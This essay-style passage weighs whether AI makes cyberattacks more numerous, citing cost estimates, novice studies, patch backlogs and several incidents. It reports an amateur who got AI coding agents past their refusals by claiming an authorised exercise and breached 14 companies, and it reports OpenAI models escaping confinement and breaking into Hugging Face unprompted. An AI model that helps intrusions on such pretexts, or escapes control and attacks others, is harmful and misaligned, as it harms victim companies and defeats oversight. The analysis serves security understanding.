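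Joos reports that, among flaws that attackers exploit, half now have a confirmed attack within 80 days of disclosure, down from 120 the year before. About 23 percent were attacked on or before the day of disclosure.

In October 2026, two groups using AI, the firm Calif and Google's security company Wiz, found critical flaws in PHP that could let an outsider take control of a server. About 70 percent of websites whose server-side language can be identified use PHP. Vaishnavi Sundararajan, a computer scientist at IIT Delhi, writes that researchers had suspected since 2004 that such an attack might be possible but had never got one to work. AI therefore contributed something that looks much like innovation, though the people using it were already experts.

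Details of the attack leaked before a patch was ready. Volunteers did much of the work on the fixes, and the first fixes didn't cover older versions of PHP. The chief executive of Cloudflare, a company that carries traffic for many websites, said that attempted attacks rose from thousands before the leak to millions. Those figures don't show how many attempts succeeded. Defenders had found the flaws first, but after the leak attackers could copy the attack without discovering anything themselves, much as Aitel had described after STORM-0558.

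### Skill, labour and the number of attacks

Aitel said in the same post that second-tier penetration testing teams, which companies hire to break into their own networks, could have carried out most high-impact operations. He meant that people overrate sophistication. But if he was right, many people already had the skill to carry out such attacks, so a shortage of skill wasn't the main thing limiting them. Most of those people have well-paid, lawful jobs and don't want to go to prison, and those willing to commit crimes have limited time.

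A model that does competent work cheaply loosens those limits. Suppose a hired team costs $20,000 per attempt and succeeds half the time. A criminal with $100,000 gets five attempts and can expect two or three break-ins. GPT-6.2 Astra's median successful run on the UK AI Security Institute's hardest range cost $168, and at that price $100,000 buys nearly 600 attempts. The model would match the team's number of break-ins if it succeeded about once in 240 tries. These figures are not a forecast, because the price comes from a simulation in which no security team was watching, and hundreds of failed attempts could alert defenders. They show that a model can add many attacks without being as good as the people it replaces. Aitel lists resources among the things that make an adversary scary, and labour is a resource.

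Tests with novices supported Aitel until recently. Researchers at RAND, an American policy institute, gave hacking challenges to novices and to more technical people, including some with a security background. Participants could use leading chatbots of August 2025 and had eight hours for the harder challenges, which hardly anyone solved. They generally struggled, and AI did not improve their results by a statistically significant amount.

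In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) then tried the same challenges again with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, running Sonnet and Opus 4.6. The agent solved every one in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. The prompts contained no meaningful security knowledge, and the humans did little except step in when a process got stuck.

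The researchers concluded that anyone who can install Claude Code can now solve these challenges. That seems a fair inference, but no novices took part in the second round. The comparison also changed two things at once, replacing older models with newer ones and a chatbot with an agent that runs commands itself. The challenges were capture-the-flag exercises with no defenders. Sperisen and colleagues say future tests should include people who try to detect and stop the attack. They also note that AI may be helping defenders, which offence-only tests don't measure.

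A real case followed the same pattern. SlashGear's *AI Let An Amateur Hacker Breach 14 Companies With Incredibly Simple Prompts* reports that the malware research group OALABS obtained the working folder of a hacker with almost no ability who had broken into at least 14 companies. The folder held more than 1,000 sessions with Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. He would paste in a list of addresses and write something like "recon this". Claude then looked for exposed services, found publicly documented flaws in them, wrote the exploits and pulled out data. When the tools objected (Claude nine times, Codex once), he claimed to be running an authorised exercise.

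The hacker doesn't seem to have made any money. One of the machines he broke into was attached to a bitcoin wallet worth about $4 million, but the file with the keys was encrypted. He also used his stolen copy of Claude to tidy up his CV, which had his real name on it. He was not a formidable adversary, even with AI, and he relied on flaws that were already public. Both points give Aitel's view some support. But Aitel concluded that AI wouldn't matter, and 14 companies suffered break-ins that this man could hardly have managed alone.

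Schneier on Security's *Cybersecurity in the Age of Instant Software* emphasizes exploitation because it gives an unsophisticated attacker abilities "far beyond their understanding". A novice can use a working exploit to get into a machine, whereas finding a flaw gives him only a technical report.

The Center for AI Safety's newsletter described two larger cases from October 2026. Reuters reported on 19 October that a criminal had used AI agents to hack into more than 100 companies autonomously. Two days later, Microsoft announced that a hacker had used an AI tool called ARTEX to automate attacks on hundreds of organisations. The newsletter's summary doesn't give the losses or the number of organisations breached in the ARTEX attacks, so these cases are better evidence that AI is increasing the number of attacks than that any one attack is catastrophic.

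The motivation for an attack may not always have to come from a person. In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped from a confined environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without anyone telling them to attack it. Aitel's argument assumes an adversary who decides whether to use AI models, so it doesn't account for models that attack on their own.

### Whether defenders have gained more

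Joshua Saxe, who founded the Meta team that tests models for hacking ability, takes a more hopeful view of the record so far. After the Hugging Face break-in, he discussed on the ChinaTalk podcast why AI has favoured defenders, who have used it to fix bugs in bulk and to monitor networks better than humans can. He also discussed why the "cyber Pearl Harbor" predicted since the early 2000s never happened. Saxe has since co-founded a security company, so he has an interest in how people see AI and defence, although a security company can profit from alarm as easily as from optimism.

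He thought a risk was looming in a form nobody could predict, and that no part of the American government was tracking all the signs of how attackers use AI. Nobody can directly observe how ransomware gangs use it, for instance, which weakens any confident claim about who is ahead, including his own. Saxe also expected governments to turn freely available models into powerful cyber weapons. If they did, AI would be helping the adversaries that Aitel already considered scary.

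The fixes are the best evidence for Saxe's view. In October Microsoft issued its largest software update ever, covering more than 1,400 flaws, many of which people had apparently found with Claude. But a flaw stays dangerous until someone writes a fix and users install it. On 25 October, Patch the Planet, OpenAI's programme for open-source software, listed 1,995 findings in 68 projects. Of these, 1,316 were still waiting for a fix, according to Exame's *OpenAI acelera busca por falhas* (2026). Maintainers had accepted 466 of the 679 patches written. Some of the findings may be minor or mistaken, but checking them also takes people's time.

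Aitel doesn't appear to have publicly revised his 2024 argument. His June 2025 essay with Geer is about how AI changes the security of code, and his later posts about AI are mostly about tools for finding and fixing flaws. Someone could build such tools and still believe an attacker gains little from them, so the posts don't show whether he has changed his mind.
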